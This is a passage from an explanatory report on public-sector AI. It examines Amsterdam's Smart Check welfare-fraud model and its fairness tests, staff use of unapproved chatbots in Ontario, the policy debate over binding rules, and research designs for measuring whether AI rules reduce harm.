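| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a pointless investigation, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistaken. When groups need investigation at different rates, as these two did, a model that makes mistakes cannot be equally fair by every measure. The city chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly.

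On that measure, the first model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality at almost twice the rate of people with a Western one. The data scientists corrected this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and they did the reverse among the other cases. The gap nearly disappeared, but the model became less fair to full-time parents.

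The city also ran the test on its own caseworkers, which governments rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

#### The pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam piloted the corrected Smart Check model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others.

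Accounts of the Amsterdam model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased while the chance of finding a problem barely changed. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that there were fewer false positives and that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, but that a bias test was inconclusive.

Lighthouse Reports has a convincing explanation for the extra investigations. The cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and part of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the margin of error on that 2.2-point gap would be about 3.1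 points.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers took over again, although the city had found their selections biased too. By mid-2025 the city had postponed a promised report on that bias several times.

Smart Check's safeguards partly worked. Amsterdam found the problem within months, whereas Sweden's social insurance agency kept its risk model for seven years after its supervisor criticised the model for unequal treatment. But approval from the privacy commission and Deloitte did not prevent the problem. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had concluded before the pilot that the model had flaws nobody could fix, but the city discovered the reversed bias only when it measured results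 during live use. Stopping the pilot reduced harm only if the model was worse than the caseworkers, which the city never established. Amsterdam chose most of the safeguards itself, so the case is better evidence about testing than about Dutch national policy.

The national register contains little of this information. Its entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at spotting applications to investigate.

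Independent tests of systems in live use are rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency based on five years of real decisions, describes comparatively few others. It mentions research on Germany's employment service, for instance, but those models were never deployed.

A court can stop a system without testing its accuracy. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life. The ruling is good evidence that binding law can change practice, but weaker evidence that it reduces harm, because claimants' safety also depends on what replaces the system. Amsterdam, for example, continued developing Smart Check after the ruling.

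### Unapproved tools and the cost of waiting

Strict rules for official AI systems don't protect people from the systems that staff use unofficially. Ontario's government had approved one generative AI website for its staff, Microsoft Copilot Chat, but unapproved sites accounted for 94% of their use of such sites from April to August 2025. Staff visited 400 AI websites in those months, and Microsoft's security software rated 244 of them unsafe, though Microsoft is not a neutral judge because it also sells the approved tool. The auditors also found that the province had no controls to stop staff from accidentally uploading citizens' personal information.

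Public First blames unapproved use of AI on a shortage of approved tools. In its survey, 64% of enthusiastic AI users in poorly equipped workplaces said they used personal logins. Ontario's experience suggests that supplying an approved tool isn't enough. Only 3% of the province's 55,000 staff had completed its course on responsible AI, and the ministry had set no targets for use of the approved chatbot. Some staff opened it in another browser without logging in, which switched off its data protection.

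Unapproved use can cancel the benefit of a good rule. Suppose officials handle 100,000 cases a year with AI and seriously harm 2 people per 1,000 cases, or 200 people. A new rule halves the rate for approved systems, but it makes approval so slow that staff take 20,000 of the cases to private chatbots, where the rate is 6 per 1,000. The approved systems now harm 80 people and the private chatbots 120, so the total is still 200. Nobody has measured these rates, but a study that covers only approved systems could find a large improvement even if total harm has not changed.

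Agencies can also evade safeguards by reclassifying the AI systems they already use. In one year, US agencies moved about one in six of their highest-risk AI uses out of that category, and some of those moves may have removed safeguards from systems that still needed them.

Delaying an AI system can also cause harm if the system works. Suppose a service decides 200,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 3% of them. If an AI system would cut that rate to 2%, each year of delay means 2,000 more wrongful refusals, but if it would raise the rate to 4%, each year of delay prevents 2,000. Officials can't tell which effect the system would have without testing it.

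Many government AI projects never get far enough to help anyone. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* reports that 58% of nearly 1,500 AI projects in a European catalogue were still planned, in development or at the pilot stage. Some of these may be good systems stuck in approval. The OECD also cites estimates that over 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other projects. Dropping failing projects early saves money.

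Strict rules are not the main reason for slow adoption. North Macedonia has neither an AI strategy nor a comprehensive legal framework for AI in government. Its innovation fund supported 48 projects with AI elements between 2018 and 2023, at a cost of €6.1 million, but none of them reached the public sector. The government launched a digital assistant for investors in 2023, but it stopped working, partly because nobody renewed its maintenance contract.

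### Binding rules, faster adoption or skills first

Amnesty International and de Zwart want the public sector to use no AI in decisions about people's lives, at least in areas such as social services. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch group that checks algorithms for ministries, would allow welfare profiling under strict conditions and without characteristics such as gender. The best argument for binding limits is that welfare applicants can't go to another provider and often don't know that software has selected them, so someone else has to restrain the agency in advance. Officials also seldom do safety work that nobody requires, according to the Lithuanian and American audits.

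Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits AI for governments, replies that people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, makes a similar point about its cancellation, which sent applicants back to a process with its own biases. This is a strong objection to a ban but a much weaker one to compulsory testing, since a government could require the same tests for its caseworkers.

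Public First, whose work Google sponsored, favours guidance and faster adoption. It recommends rules that explicitly permit low-risk tasks such as drafting and summarising, quick access to approved tools, and governance that develops as use grows. Lithuania's economy ministry also prefers light regulation and plans to legislate only where EU law requires it. Supporters can point out that staff already use AI, so slow approval mostly affects whether the tools they use are secure. Clear permission could also help cautious officials, because the OECD finds that a lack of guidance contributes to risk aversion.

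An official would need to know more than the name of a task to apply the rule safely, because the same task can be low-risk in one office and dangerous in another. Summarising a press release is harmless, for example, but summarising a benefit applicant's medical reports is not.

The OECD calls skills gaps the most common obstacle to AI in government, and EUROSAI found a shortage of AI experts in all twelve countries it covered. EUROSAI's leaders also want audit offices to learn how to examine AI systems themselves. The case for investing in skills first is that every other policy depends on them. An official who doesn't know how the fairness measures in Amsterdam's tests differ can't judge an impact assessment. In a 2024 union survey of 2,000 Australian federal public servants, 92% said they had received no AI training. Governments can hire contractors instead, but the OECD reports that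 contractors can cost three to four times as much per person.

De Zwart replies that Amsterdam had skilled people who used every recommended method on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Skilled auditors also need power, or someone with power who will listen, as Sweden's social insurance supervisor found. Even so, the case for skills is in one respect the best supported of the three. In both Ontario and Amsterdam, people found the problems because they had the data and knew how to examine it, and a legal duty to monitor would have achieved little without them.

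### Why a comparison of countries cannot settle it

It is hard to tell whether strict rules make government AI safer by comparing harm in countries with and without them, because capable states tend both to regulate AI and to use more of it. These states also have better data, better-trained staff, and more courts and auditors, any of which could reduce harm even if the AI rules did nothing.

Suppose 10 of 20 countries have capable administrations. These states seriously harm 1 person per 1,000 cases and discover 60% of the harm, while the other 10 harm 3 per 1,000 and discover 10%. Suppose also that eight of the capable states and two of the others have strict AI rules, and that the rules have no effect.

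| | True harm per 1,000 cases | Recorded harm per 1,000 cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten countries with strict rules | 1.4 | 0.54 |
| Ten countries without | 2.6 | 0.36 |

The useless rules would seem to cut harm by almost half if a researcher had the true figures. But a researcher would have only the recorded figures, and the rules would then seem to increase harm by 50%.

Statisticians can adjust for differences in wealth or administrative quality, but only a few dozen countries have usable data, and they differ in many ways. Harm can also lead to new policy. The Dutch childcare scandal led to demands for more openness about algorithms, so a study that compared recorded harm with current rules might find that openness is associated with scandal.

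### Better tests

The EU's AI Act will create a better comparison from December 2027, because member states will have the same duties but will enforce them differently. Some will be able to fine public bodies and others won't. Researchers could compare the change in wrongful decisions in each group:

effect = fall in states with fines − fall in states without fines

If wrongful decisions fell from 3% to 2% in the first group and from 3.2% to 2.7% in the second, the estimated effect of fines would be 0.5 percentage points. Comparing these changes removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, but it assumes that they would otherwise have changed at the same pace. States that choose fines may already have been improving faster. The exemption for many older systems until 2030 would also make the effect harder to detect. Nobody can have done this study yet, and governments would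 have to start recording errors before the duties begin.

Another approach is to study one commercial tool in several countries. Researchers could give the same 500 invented case files to officials in Canada, Britain and Australia who use the same version of a chatbot, then count the serious errors in their finished summaries. The product would be the same, so any differences would come from factors such as settings, training and checking. Invented files would also avoid privacy problems. But officials who know they are in a study may check more carefully than usual.

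Researchers could also choose similar services in two countries, such as housing support for similar tenants, and have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of decisions from each. The reviewers would need about 2,300 decisions from each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 1%, and about 10,800 from each if the rates were 2% and 1.5%.

Privacy law need not prevent this. Amsterdam ran Lighthouse Reports' tests on its own computers and returned only totals, broken down by characteristics such as age, gender and nationality. Other governments could copy this method, although it requires some trust and Amsterdam couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

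Before-and-after studies require fewer resources because they need only one country. Canada set a deadline of 24 June 2026 for existing systems to comply with its directive, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada. Researchers could compare errors in those systems before and after the deadline, using systems that already complied as a control group. This will work only if departments recorded errors before June and researchers also follow systems that departments retired or relabelled to avoid the rule.

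Researchers have already carried out parts of these designs. *Applied and Filtered* follows one agency over five years, and Lighthouse Reports tested Smart Check before and after the correction for bias. Each study covers only one country, so neither can separate the effect of national policy from the effects of everything else about that country.

Governments could learn more from their own pilots by assigning cases at random. According to Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam's Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during its pilot, so the city had no caseworker screening from the same period to compare it with. If Amsterdam had sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers, it could have compared the two on similar people. With 800 applications in each group and a wrongful-flag rate of around 10%, it could reliably have detected only differences of about four percentage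 points or more, so it would also have needed a longer pilot to detect smaller ones.
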